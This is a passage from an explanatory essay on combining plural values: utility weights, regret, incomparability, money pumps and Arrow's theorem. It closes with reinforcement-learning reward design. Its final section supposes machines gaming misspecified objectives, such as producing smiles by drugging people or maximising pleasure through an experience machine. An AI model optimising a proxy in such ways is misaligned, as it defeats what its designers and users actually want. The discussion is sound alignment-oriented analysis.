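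His experiment suggests that some people do this. Swing weights put the Cavalier above the Saturn for six of the 42 participants. Monat also asked people to weight the attributes in general, ignoring the three cars, and applied those weights to a much wider range of prices. Among people whose two sets of weights ranked the cars differently, the median weight on price was 0.36 in general and 0.33 for the $200 swing. Among everyone else, it was 0.32 in general and 0.11 for the swing. Monat concludes that analysts should use general importance weights and wide scales instead of swings. But he counts preferring the Cavalier to the Saturn as a mistake, and someone might sensibly prefer saving $100 to gaining one mile per gallon and one point of style.

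People who don't adjust their weights may be answering a different but reasonable question. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggested that people judge importance over the range of alternatives they consider plausible, whatever options the experimenter offers. Monat gives the example of someone who says that saving lives is ten times as important as saving money. If asked to weigh trillions of dollars against the life of a mass murderer, she would probably say she hadn't meant that. She had an unstated range in mind. However, von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights based on other ranges.

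Bridge design shows how both kinds of answer can be right. If every proposed bridge is far safer than the law requires, the differences in safety may deserve almost no weight, and some analysts say that safety has become unimportant. Monat replies that safety is still vital and only the small differences are unimportant. Similarly, a person who says that happiness matters more than knowledge may be comparing the range from agony to bliss with the range from a pass in chemistry to a distinction.

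### Values that multiply

So far the values have added up, but sometimes one is worth little without another. Suppose a man's utility is his health multiplied by his friendship, u = h × f, and he has 10 units of each, so u = 100. If he lost all his health, he would lose all 100 units of utility, perhaps because he would be too ill to see anyone. He would also lose all 100 if he lost all his friends. Health and friendship therefore each account for 100 per cent of his utility, and their shares add up to 200 per cent.

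Adding health and friendship one at a time, starting from nothing, doesn't show which weighs more, because whichever the man gets first adds nothing and the second adds 100. Averaging the two orders, as Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what players gain by cooperating, gives health and friendship half each, however much of either the man has. At the margin, an extra unit of health adds f and an extra unit of friendship adds h, so he gains more from whichever he has less of.

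Whether each value has its own term depends partly on how we write the function. If both amounts are above zero, log h + log f ranks sure outcomes in the same order as h × f, but it gives health and friendship separate terms. Which term is larger depends on the units. With 2 units of health and 50 of friendship, the terms are about 0.3 and 1.7 in base 10, so friendship's is larger. If we measure health in units a hundredth of the size, its term becomes about 2.3, so health's is larger.

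A person's choices between gambles can show whether the product or the sum of logarithms represents his preferences. For example, he might be offered either 10 units of each good for sure, or a coin toss between 1 unit of each and 100 units of each. If he maximises expected h × f, the sure thing is worth 100 and the toss is worth about 5,000. If he maximises expected log h + log f, using base-10 logarithms, both are worth 2. But the difference may reflect his attitude to risk rather than how health and friendship combine. This objection is close to Sen's objection to Harsanyi.

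### When separate terms exist

Preferential independence is the condition that allows separate terms. A group of values is preferentially independent of the rest if a person's preferences between different amounts of those values never depend on how much of the others she has. This condition can easily fail. A healthy woman may be willing to leave her friends for a city with a great library, but if she were ill, she might stay near people who could look after her. Her trade-off between friendship and knowledge would then depend on her health.

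Decision analysts call values mutually preferentially independent if every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest. Debreu's *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959, published in 1960) shows that a complete, transitive and continuous ranking then has an additive utility function, provided at least three values matter. With only two values, the ranking must also satisfy the Thomsen condition, according to *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made preferential independence a standard part of decision analysis in their 1976 textbook.

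For the terms in the theorem's additive function to show how much a change matters, the values must be difference independent as well as preferentially independent. This means that the strength of a person's preference for one level of health over another doesn't depend on how much she has of anything else. A product of three values meets the theorem's condition of preferential independence, because how someone trades health against friendship doesn't depend on her knowledge, and its additive function is the sum of the logarithms. But if u = h × f measures strength of preference, the values aren't difference independent, since going from 1 unit of health to 2 adds 1 for someone with 1 unit of friendship and 10 for someone with 10. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points out that some published applications cite only preferential independence when they justify adding. Even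 when both conditions hold, we can still move a constant from one term to another, as with the man's sleep, so we can compare only swings.

### A future with one flaw

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use a product to think about humanity's whole future. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best future people could feasibly achieve. They measure value by gambles, as we measured Rosa's utilities, and set extinction at zero.

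One argument is that a single flaw could forfeit most of a future's value, even if everyone in it were happy and free. For example, a world of happy, free clones might lack diversity. If friendship and knowledge matter for their own sake, a universe full of blissful machines without either would lose nearly all the value it could have had. If only experience matters, a universe of rich and varied lives might waste resources that could have supported blissful machines instead.

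As a toy model, they suppose that the value of the future is the product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the expected value of the product is only (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future that is better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. If we count 0.48 as the best feasible future, only about 1.5 per cent of futures are mostly great. (Elsewhere they put the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile, which would make mostly-great futures even rarer.)

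No factor in this model is always the most important. The one that matters most is whichever is lowest, as sleep is for someone who hasn't had any. If four factors are at 0.9 and one is at 0.1, their product is about 0.066. Raising the lowest to 0.2 doubles the product, while raising one of the others to 1 increases it by only a ninth.

The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. If the five factors rose and fell together, the expected value would be 1/6, and about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great. Some correlation seems likely, since a society that thinks carefully about one moral question may well think carefully about others. A score of zero for diversity would make the world of happy clones exactly as bad as extinction, which is hard to believe. The essay says only that such a world could fall far short of ideal.

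Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that people should prefer a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Plenty of people would refuse that gamble. By the essay's definition of value, anyone who refuses it values the guaranteed future at more than 60 per cent of the near-best one.

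They offer the product as only one model, and their more technical argument reaches a similar conclusion by adding the values of good and bad things instead of multiplying them. Suppose the total value of good things can never exceed 1, the total value of bad things can never fall below −1, and one star system full of either gets halfway to its limit. A civilisation that filled the reachable universe with happy people, except for a single star system full of misery, would score just under 0.5, so it would not be mostly great. Ending the misery in that star system would roughly double the value of the whole future, while adding a million more happy star systems would make almost no difference.

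## Objections from conflicting and incomparable values

When values are combined by adding or multiplying them, a large enough gain in one can usually make up for a loss in another. Many pluralists object that something can still be lost even when the gain is larger than the loss, and some add that there is often no fact about which is larger. If they are right, a single criterion may leave out part of what matters or fail to rank some options.

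### Regret after the right choice

Suppose a geologist gives up a place on an Antarctic expedition to look after her father in the last months of his life. She thinks she chose rightly and would do the same again, but she regrets missing the expedition. Her regret doesn't seem confused. But if she had taken a $20 bill instead of a $10 bill, it would be odd for her to regret the $10.

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin argued that people must choose between equally ultimate ends, and that pursuing some means sacrificing others. Bernard Williams agreed in his essay "Conflicts of Values" and denied that such a conflict must be a sign of muddled thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Williams and Michael Stocker among those who argue that people can reasonably regret the outcome of a correct choice.

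In 1996 an online review called BEARS published several philosophers' comments on an article about this argument by Thomas Hurka. One of them, Johnson, explained clearly why regret seems to require more than one value. His explanation goes roughly like this:

1. It is rational to regret a lesser good only if it had something that the greater good lacks.
2. If there is only one kind of good, the greater good lacks nothing that the lesser one had.
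3. So if there is only one kind of good, nobody can rationally regret a lesser good.
4. But people sometimes can.
5. So there is more than one kind of good.

This fits both examples. The $20 bill will buy anything the $10 bill would, but the geologist learned nothing about Antarctica by nursing her father.

Stocker (1996) points out that his version of the argument covers only some regrets. It is about someone who could have taken the other option, believes she was right not to, and still reasonably regrets not taking it. It doesn't cover regret over a bad choice, such as staying in bed and missing a train, which people can feel whatever they value. Nor does it cover regret that a good thing wasn't better.

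### Whether a monist can explain it

Hurka is a pluralist, but he rejects step 2. Suppose a nurse can give ten units of pleasure to Bea or five to Carl, and chooses Bea. Bea's ten units don't contain Carl's five the way $20 contains $10. The nurse can therefore regret that Carl got nothing, even if she thinks pleasure is the only good.

In his reply to the commentators, Hurka (1996) gives two more cases, in which the pleasures come at different times or feel different. Someone might choose the greater pleasure of eating bagels over the lesser pleasure of discussing philosophy. Both are pleasures, but the first doesn't include the second.

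Hurka derives this from the general view that people should care about each good in proportion to its value. So the nurse should be more pleased about Bea than sorry about Carl, but she should still be somewhat sorry. Hooker (1996) adds that, on Hurka's view, regret should fade as the lost good becomes a more remote possibility. Hurka also argues that if both goods existed, people could take some pleasure in the smaller one without thinking of it as a different kind of good, so he doesn't see why they would need to think of it that way to regret losing it.

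McIntyre (1996) doubts that this covers regret. According to Hurka, she thinks regret involves the thought that the other outcome would have been better, which the nurse doesn't believe. Hurka answers that it would have been better for Carl. McIntyre objects that this judges the outcome while ignoring Bea. Hurka replies that pluralists do much the same when they say a lost option would have been better with respect to knowledge, ignoring everything else. This seems a good reply, since the geologist doesn't think the expedition would have been better overall either.

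Stocker objects instead that the nurse's regret already involves more than one value. If she cares who gets the pleasure and not just how much there is, he thinks she is treating Bea's pleasure and Carl's pleasure as different goods. A difference in location alone doesn't make two pleasures different goods. Stocker says he couldn't reasonably regret seeing *Fargo* at the 68th Street cinema rather than the one on 83rd Street if the pleasure would have been exactly the same. He also warns that a theorist can make any theory look monist by hiding its values in the rule for deciding what to do. For example, the theorist could say that pleasure is the only good but counts for more when it belongs to one's own child.

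The warning is sensible, but it doesn't apply to all of Hurka's cases. A man choosing between bagels and philosophy may want as much pleasure as possible, no matter whose it is. Hurka counts a theory as monist if it gives the same explanation of why every good thing is good. That includes the theory that bagels, philosophy and Carl's pleasure are good only because they are pleasant. If every difference that can make regret reasonable counts as a difference in value, reasonable regret requires several values by definition, and monists have no reason to worry about it.

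Stocker's way of counting values also has a drawback. It makes each person's happiness a separate value, so there are billions of values. Hurka prefers a theory with perhaps five or twenty kinds of good, because it is simpler and allows the same regrets.

So regret doesn't seem to refute monism. It shows that some goods can't be replaced, which is easy to confuse with their being different in kind. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, an SS doctor at Auschwitz makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. Whichever she saves, she will grieve for the other, but not because the two children's lives have different kinds of value.

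### The lawyer and the clarinettist

The geologist thinks one option was better, but sometimes neither option seems to be. In an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. It might seem to follow that they are equally good, but a slight improvement suggests otherwise. Let A be the legal career, A+ the same career with an extra $500 a year, and B the musical career. Then:

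1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good either.

Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces similar arguments about preferences to the 1950s.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes a tie between two options from a preferential gap. Someone choosing between two pots with ten dollar bills in each will take the first if it gains one more bill. But someone torn between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be torn if a dollar is added to the egg. A person with such a preferential gap violates the completeness axiom, so no single utility function represents their preferences.

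The small-improvement argument is often used to support pluralism, but incomparability and pluralism don't imply each other. A pluralist can think there is an exact exchange rate between money and music. And if pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, as Mill thought, two pleasures might be impossible to rank even for someone who valued only pleasure.

Step 1 is the easiest to doubt. Suppose two large jars are full of uncounted coins. If we add a penny to the first jar, we still can't tell which holds more money, but this doesn't show that neither holds more. Perhaps the young clarinettist's choice is similar, and one career would be better for her if only she knew enough about both. To reject this possibility, we have to think that she would still be torn after living both lives and remembering them perfectly. Many people find that plausible, though nobody has been able to check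 it.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague

If step 1 is true, something has to explain how A and B are related. Raz thinks they are incomparable, and that treating some things as incomparable is part of what those things are to us. For example, most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being a good companion. He doesn't say that these people think companionship is worth more. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

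Chang's own view is that the careers are comparable but that "better", "worse" and "equally good" don't cover every way of comparing things. She says they are on a par. To argue for this, she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with somebody hopeless. The argument works backwards from the end:

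1. The hopeless sculptor is worse than Mozart, so the two are comparable.
2. A small difference in one respect can't make two things incomparable if they were comparable before.
3. So the next sculptor up is comparable with Mozart, and so is the one after that, all the way to Michelangelo.

If Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart but is neither better, worse nor equal, there must be a fourth relation.

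The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. *Parity and Comparability* objects that this step may beg the question and that it leaves very little room for incomparability. Someone who thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable will think that incomparability starts at some small difference in the series, since all the differences are small. The argument also resembles the well-known bad argument that, because losing one hair can't make a man bald, no man can go bald by losing his hairs one at a time.

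The meaning of "on a par" is also unclear. Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that one thing is better than another if reason requires people to prefer it, and that the two are on a par if reason permits people to prefer either. This fits the example of the careers, since two sensible people could know all the facts and choose differently.

John Broome thinks the problem is vagueness. Some men are definitely bald and some definitely aren't, but for others it is indeterminate. "Better than" may have borderline cases too, and the comparison between A and B could be one. If so, the claim that one career is better is neither true nor false, whereas Raz and Chang think it is false.

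Broome also argues that vagueness would leave no room for incomparability. If some legal careers in a range from dreadful to wonderful are incomparable with B, then at some point in the range they stop being incomparable with B and become better. This point is presumably vague, so there is a borderline career that is definitely not worse than B and may or may not be better. Broome accepts the principle that if one thing is definitely not worse than another, and it isn't definite that it's not better, then it is better. By this principle, the borderline career is better than B, so it isn't borderline. The boundary therefore can't be vague, but such boundaries always are, so no careers can be incomparable with B. Many philosophers reject Broome's principle and have offered counterexamples to it.

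In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Chang denies that hard comparisons are borderline cases of a vague word. This view has some plausibility. A barber and his customer who can't agree whether a man is bald can settle the matter by deciding to count him as bald, but the young clarinettist will still wonder what to do even if she decides to count law as "better".

If Broome is right, a single criterion may apply to everything, though its verdicts may sometimes be vague. On Raz's view, there are some pairs of options that it cannot compare.

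### Several functions in place of one

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern admitted in 1944 that people might not be able to compare everything. They thought a theory was still possible with a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they didn't work it out. Economists later did, by representing a person's preferences with a set of utility functions U:

p ≽ q if and only if Eₚ(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

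Here p and q are gambles, and Eₚ(u) is the expected value of p according to the function u. So she prefers p to q only if p's expected value is at least as high as q's according to every function, and higher according to at least one. The careers example, which is invented, needs only two functions. The first gives more weight to security and the second to music.

| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A: law | 6 | 3 |
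| A+: law with a raise | 7 | 4 |
| B: clarinet | 4 | 8 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, so A+ is better than A. They rank A and B differently, so neither of those is better than the other. They also rank A+ and B differently, so even with the raise, neither A+ nor B is better.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that some set of functions represents a person's preferences under fairly general conditions. The preferences need only be transitive and satisfy the independence axiom and a slightly stronger version of continuity. The set isn't quite unique. For example, adding the average of u₁ and u₂ as a third function would change nothing, because the average ranks one option above another whenever u₁ and u₂ both do.

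In 1962, Robert Aumann took a different approach, looking for a single function that agrees with every preference a person does have. A 2002 draft of the later paper, written under the pseudonym Manolo, points out that nobody can work back from Aumann's function to the preferences. If we add the two columns, A gets 9, A+ gets 11 and B gets 12. This correctly puts A+ above A, but it also puts B first, a preference she doesn't have. If we count u₁ twice, the totals are 15, 18 and 16, and A+ comes first. Both sets of totals agree with the preferences she does have, so neither shows which career matters more to her.

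The set of functions can have surprising implications for gambles. Caspar Hare imagines a choice like this one. Suppose B+ is the musical career with a small bonus, worth 5 on u₁ and 9 on u₂. The first gamble gives A+ if a coin lands heads and B+ if it lands tails. The second gives B on heads and A on tails. However the coin lands, the first gamble's outcome isn't better than the second's, because the two functions disagree. But the first gamble has the higher expected value on both functions (6 against 5 on u₁, and 6.5 against 5.5 on u₂), so it is the one to choose on this view. Hare agrees that people should choose it, since it gives them the same chances of law and music plus a guaranteed bonus, and this seems right.

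None of this shows whether Raz, Chang or Broome is right. The two functions could stand for two values, two ways of weighing values that reason permits, or two ways of making the word "better" precise. But the model makes Chang's argument from the series of sculptors less convincing. Suppose Mozart scores 8 on the first function and 6.5 on the second, while the sculptors all score 6 on the first but go down from 9 to 1 on the second. The sculptor who scores 7 on the second is incomparable with Mozart, and the next, who scores 6, is worse than him. In this model, a small difference in one respect can make two people incomparable without any inconsistency.

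### Trading in a circle

The usual objection to preferential gaps is that they can cost people money. Suppose a woman has A+. Someone offers her B in exchange, and she accepts because she doesn't prefer A+ to B. He then offers her A for B, and she accepts because she doesn't prefer B to A. She now has A and has lost the raise for nothing. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

Nothing in her preferences forces her to make these trades, however. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the completeness axiom but accepts this point. He thinks she should refuse the first trade, because it can't lead to anything she prefers to A+ and might lead to something worse. He then describes a longer series in which this sort of caution does her harm. With invented sums, it goes like this:

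1. She can pay $100 and keep her legal career, or go on.
2. She can pay $200 and keep it, or go on.
3. She can take the musical career, or go on.
4. She must choose between the legal career with nothing to pay and the musical career with $100 to pay.

The sums are too small to make her prefer one career to the other, so at step 4 she might choose either. Going on at step 3 therefore risks leaving her with music less $100, which is worse than music, and can't get her anything she prefers to music. If she is cautious, she will take the musical career at step 3. Her choice at step 2 is then effectively between law less $200 and music, and she might take either. So going on at step 1 risks law less $200 and offers nothing she prefers to law less $100. She pays the $100 immediately, although she could have gone on three times and kept her legal career for free.

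An obvious reply is that she should go on three times and keep her legal career for free. Thornley generalizes this into a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. At step 4 she has already turned down the musical career, so she won't pay $100 to take it, and she can therefore go on safely. In the original pump, she won't trade B for A because she has already turned down A+.

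Thornley argues that this policy protects her from every money pump for completeness without ever making her act against a preference. It could make her do so only if she had turned down an option X, the policy ruled out Y because she likes it less than X, and the only option left was Z, which she likes even less than Y. She would then like both Y and Z less than X, so if she had known what was coming, she would have kept X. The argument assumes that her strict preferences are transitive and that she knows all the offers in advance. If she didn't, Thornley says, we can blame her loss on her ignorance of the offers.

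Gustafsson rejects this kind of policy because he thinks options that are no longer available shouldn't affect a choice. A+ is gone by the time she chooses between B and A, so he considers it a sunk cost, like the price of a ticket for a play she isn't enjoying. But people usually object to honouring sunk costs because it means giving up something better, and here she gives up nothing she prefers. If she has no preference between B and A, she may as well use her memory of past options to choose.

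Broome and Chang offer other reasons for her to stick to her choice. Broome says that when she chooses law over music, she also chooses it over any worse career in music. She can change her mind later, provided she disowns the first decision. Chang says that when two options are on a par, a person can commit to one and so give herself a new reason to stay with it.

An odd consequence of the policy is that two people with the same preferences and the same two offers may have to choose differently because one of them turned down a raise last year. A critic could also say that, after enough choices, someone who follows the policy will appear to have compared everything all along. That may be true, but she could have chosen differently at the beginning, and would then appear to have a different ranking.

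### Choosing without a common scale

A person can avoid money pumps and still not know which career to choose. One modest rule permits choosing any option that isn't worse than another. The woman can then choose A+ or B but not A. Raz thinks either choice is fully reasonable because she has good reasons for each. Chang agrees if the two are on a par, but thinks nothing could justify choosing either if they were incomparable.

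The main problem with this rule is that it eliminates few options when there are many values. Suppose someone has 100 job offers, and how well a job does on one value is unrelated to how well it does on the others. If a job counts as worse only when another beats it on every value, an average of about 5 jobs will be left with two values, and about 44 with five.

A second method is lexical priority, which puts one value first and uses her other values only to break ties. This always gives an answer if amounts of each value are exact, even if no utility function represents the ranking. But it assumes away the difficulty of comparing the careers. A slightly better library would decide where she lives, whatever happened to her friendships. Exact ties are rare, so her other values would rarely matter, and Rawls's complaint about living for a single dominant end applies almost as well to this method.

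A third method is to give each value one vote, so that the chooser needs to know only which option is better in each respect, not by how much. For example, a man deciding where to retire might give one vote each to knowledge, friendship and pleasure.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | City | Village | Coast |
| Friendship | Village | Coast | City |
| Pleasure | Coast | City | Village |

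The city beats the village by two votes to one, on knowledge and pleasure. The village beats the coast on knowledge and friendship, and the coast beats the city on friendship and pleasure. Each value ranks the places consistently, but the majority votes form a cycle, so his choice depends on the order in which he compares them. If he compares the city with the village first and then the winner with the coast, he will retire to the coast. If he starts with the village and the coast, he will end up in the city.

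The Marquis de Condorcet described such circles among voters in the eighteenth century. McGarvey's *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) shows that, with enough voters, majority voting can produce any pattern of preferences, including circles less neat than this one.

We might hope that a cleverer method would avoid the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, in a sense, no method can. His theorem is about voters, but it applies equally to values. If there are at least three options, no rule for combining a fixed number of rankings can meet all of these conditions:

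- Whatever the separate rankings are, the rule produces a complete and transitive overall ranking.
- If every value ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- How two options compare overall depends only on how each value ranks those two.
- No value is a dictator, meaning that the overall ranking doesn't always follow one value's strict preferences, whatever the others are.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Lexical priority meets the first three but makes the first value a dictator. This is a serious fault in an election, because the other voters have a right to be heard, but it is less clearly a fault here, since nobody is wronged if friendship always comes before pleasure. Someone who wanted one value to override all the others might welcome the theorem. But the theorem doesn't show which value to choose, because any of them could be the dictator.

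There is also a well-known way around Arrow's result. His rules use only the order in which each value ranks the options. If the man could say that the village's advantage in friendship was three times as large as the city's advantage in pleasure, he could add up the advantages and avoid a circular ranking. But that comparison requires a common scale, and people who think his options are incomparable deny that he has one.

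### May's experiment

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, tested whether individuals have circular preferences. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. X therefore beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth.

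| Choices | Students |
|---|---|
| X, then Y, then Z (the order of intelligence) | 21 |
| X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X | 17 |
| Y, then Z, then X (the order of looks) | 12 |
| Some other order | 12 |

Seventeen students, or 27 per cent, had circular preferences, all in the direction that voting by attributes would predict. More than half of the students ranked the partners in the order that intelligence alone or looks alone would give, but nobody ranked them in order of wealth. The group as a whole also had circular preferences, choosing X over Y by 39 to 23, Y over Z by 57 to 5, and Z over X by 33 to 29.

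May concluded that utility theory can't describe people's actual preferences in many economic situations, even approximately. The choices of 62 students among hypothetical spouses are weak evidence for such a broad claim. The 17 students whose choices formed a circle may not have had circular preferences. If each student had answered every question independently, with the same chance of choosing each partner as the group as a whole, about 19 would have produced the same circle. Some of the 17 may have been counting attributes, and others may have been unable to decide between X and Z. Asking everyone the same questions several times would help to tell them apart, because those who were counting attributes should repeat the same circle each time.

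## Giving a machine a single objective

May's students were choosing between imaginary spouses, so inconsistent preferences did no harm. A designer who trains a machine to maximise a number has to be more careful, because she must decide in advance what raises the number. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the designer sets the rule for giving rewards so that it encourages the behaviour she wants. If the rule leaves out something people care about, the training does nothing to protect it.

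Deciding what the number should stand for can be surprisingly hard. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested teaching a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and rewarding it when they were happy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky's post *Magical Categories* quotes Hibbard's indignant reply that a machine this clever would recognise human expressions better than people do and wouldn't be fooled by tiny pictures. The reply seems fair about pictures, but a drug that kept everyone smiling all day would produce real human smiles, and the designer would still have to decide whether she wanted those. If she rewarded pleasant experiences instead, the machine might put everyone in Nozick's tank.

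*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the designer's task to writing a contract. An ideal contract would cover every situation that could arise, but some things that matter cannot be observed or proved in court. People usually cope with the gaps. A house-sitter whose contract mentions only the plants will still phone the owner if a pipe bursts, because she knows what people expect of house-sitters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to work out how a machine could fill gaps in a similar way.

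### Deriving everything from one goal

In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky describes meeting many people who believed they had found one simple goal that would make a superintelligence safe. One such goal is to increase complexity. When he asks what would happen to a mother's love for her children, a supporter answers that the machine would see how complicated the relationship is and encourage it.

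Yudkowsky's first objection is that a machine looking for complexity wouldn't stop at families. It would go on to look for something more complex, which might have no people in it. His second is that the supporter argues backwards. If the supporter valued only complexity, he would recommend a mother's love because it makes the world more complex, and he would lose interest in it if it turned out to be simple. Instead he recommends complexity because it would lead to love, so he seems to value love already. The same could be said of someone who calls knowledge the most important thing and then defends it by listing the diseases it has cured.

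The objection about direction is weaker than it looks. A physicist can support a theory of gravity by showing that it predicts the tides, without thinking gravity exists for the sake of the tides. In the same way, a hedonist can cite love as evidence that his theory agrees with what people believe on reflection. Sidgwick argued in much this way, and he was also willing to say that knowledge and beauty are worth pursuing only for the happiness they bring. So Yudkowsky's criticism applies to people who would drop their principle once they saw what it required, but not to everyone with a simple theory.

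Yudkowsky also argues that people have many separate desires. Parents don't love their children because they have worked out that it serves some other goal, and a utility function can have any number of terms. This seems right as psychology, but Crisp could accept it and still say that only enjoyment is good for people. The point matters more to someone designing a machine, who has to know what people want even if some of it isn't good for them.

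One commenter on the post recommended trying to compress one's morality into as few values as possible and looking for places where the compressed version went wrong. The commenter had often found that the original morality needed to change. That could easily be true when the compressed version leaves out a prejudice, but it is less convincing when it leaves out special concern for a friend.

Another commenter suggested giving the machine just one goal, to interpret its instructions correctly, so that it would ask questions whenever it was unsure. This may be the best reply. The machine would have a single objective, but its designer wouldn't have to believe that people have a single value, because the objective would refer to their values without listing them. Someone else in the thread objected that a machine might understand people's values without being motivated to act on them, but the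 proposal was to supply that motive. It doesn't explain how to reward a machine for doing what people mean, and not merely for getting them to say they are satisfied.

### Leaving out one value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that even a nearly complete list of human values could be disastrous. Unless machines inherit human values in detail, he thinks, the future "will contain almost nothing of worth". He gives three examples of a powerful machine whose goals lack one thing:

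- Without the human dislike of boredom, it might find the best possible experience and replay it for ever.
- Without any concern for whether experiences correspond to something real, it might produce the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend when nobody had done either.
- Without any concern for experience, it might make real discoveries in a universe where nobody was conscious to enjoy them.

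He claims only that more than one omission would be this bad, not that every omission would be. He also says that a full defence would need most of his earlier posts, so the argument here rests largely on the examples. Some are more persuasive than others. Hardly anyone would want the universe with no experience in it. The universe full of imaginary friendships is Nozick's machine on a larger scale, and some hedonists would be content with it.

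*On the fragility of values* replies that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust afterwards. Suppose U is a correct utility function and the best possible world scores 100 on it, but the designer mistakenly adds an irrelevant term W, which is always between 0 and 1. A machine that maximises U + W will never choose a world that scores below 99 on U, because the best world would have a higher total. An error that changes every score only slightly therefore does little harm. But forgetting to include friendship might change the scores of some worlds enormously, even if the omission could be corrected in one line.

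A comment on that post points out that people produce many things they aren't trying to maximise, such as carbon dioxide. A machine might likewise produce friendship as a by-product. The comment also says that leaving out an instrumental value does no harm, since it was never an ultimate goal, and suggests that autonomy is such a value. Both points are reasonable, but people make carbon dioxide because it comes with things they want, and they make less when they find a cheaper way to get those things without it. Friendship would be safe only as long as the machine couldn't reach its goal more efficiently without it.

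Another worry is that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the universe had produced creatures with the right values. One participant in the discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?* answers that a species first evolves certain values and then approves of them because it judges by those same values. The approval isn't surprising, and Newsome's pebble-sorters would approve of their own values too. Yudkowsky accepts that he is judging by human standards and thinks there is nothing else to judge by. His argument is therefore about what would matter to us, and it doesn't show that variety or friendship is simply important, in Williams's sense.

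### The reward hypothesis

Many researchers in reinforcement learning have assumed that one number is enough, provided the designer chooses it well. Richard Sutton stated this as the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In a common version, the sum is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a lower γ makes later rewards count for less.

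In "Reward is Enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further, proposing that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel's reward might be surviving for longer, and a kitchen robot's might be its user's healthy eating. Silver and his colleagues acknowledged that an agent may have several objectives, but said that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of them.

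Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted combinations can't represent every reasonable goal. Suppose the kitchen robot can serve three menus. Salads score 10 for health and 0 for enjoyment, cakes score 0 and 10, and a mixed menu scores 4 on each. If the weights add up to 1, the mixed menu always gets 4, while either salads or cakes must get at least 5. So no choice of weights makes the mixed menu best, although many people would choose it. A single number can still rank it first if the robot multiplies the scores instead of adding them, because the mixed menu then gets 16 and the others get 0. Vamplew and colleagues also mention lexical priority, which is a harder case because it may be impossible to represent with a single number.

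Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Natural selection favours whatever leads to reproduction, but animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Pain demands an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days, so they think a single signal couldn't combine them. This isn't convincing, because a single score could combine the drives by giving hunger more weight as the hours pass.

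Their practical argument is better. A robot that has learned about health and enjoyment separately can change the balance between them as soon as its owner develops diabetes. It couldn't do this if it had seen only the total, because it would have no record of how much of it came from health. Vamplew and colleagues add that building general intelligence around a single reward would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour, even if it worked.

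### Goals that a reward cannot express

Mathematicians have since made parts of this dispute precise. Their results mostly concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the present situation and action. These are standard because it would be hard for a program to learn from rewards that depended on its entire history.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. One is telling a robot on a grid to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another requires a robot with two situations and two actions to use each action once. For example, suppose a robot must paint a kitchen and then a hall, each either red or blue. The owner wants the rooms to be different colours and doesn't mind which is which. If k is the reward for the kitchen and h is the reward for the hall, then

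(k_red + h_blue) + (k_blue + h_red) = (k_red + h_red) + (k_blue + h_blue)

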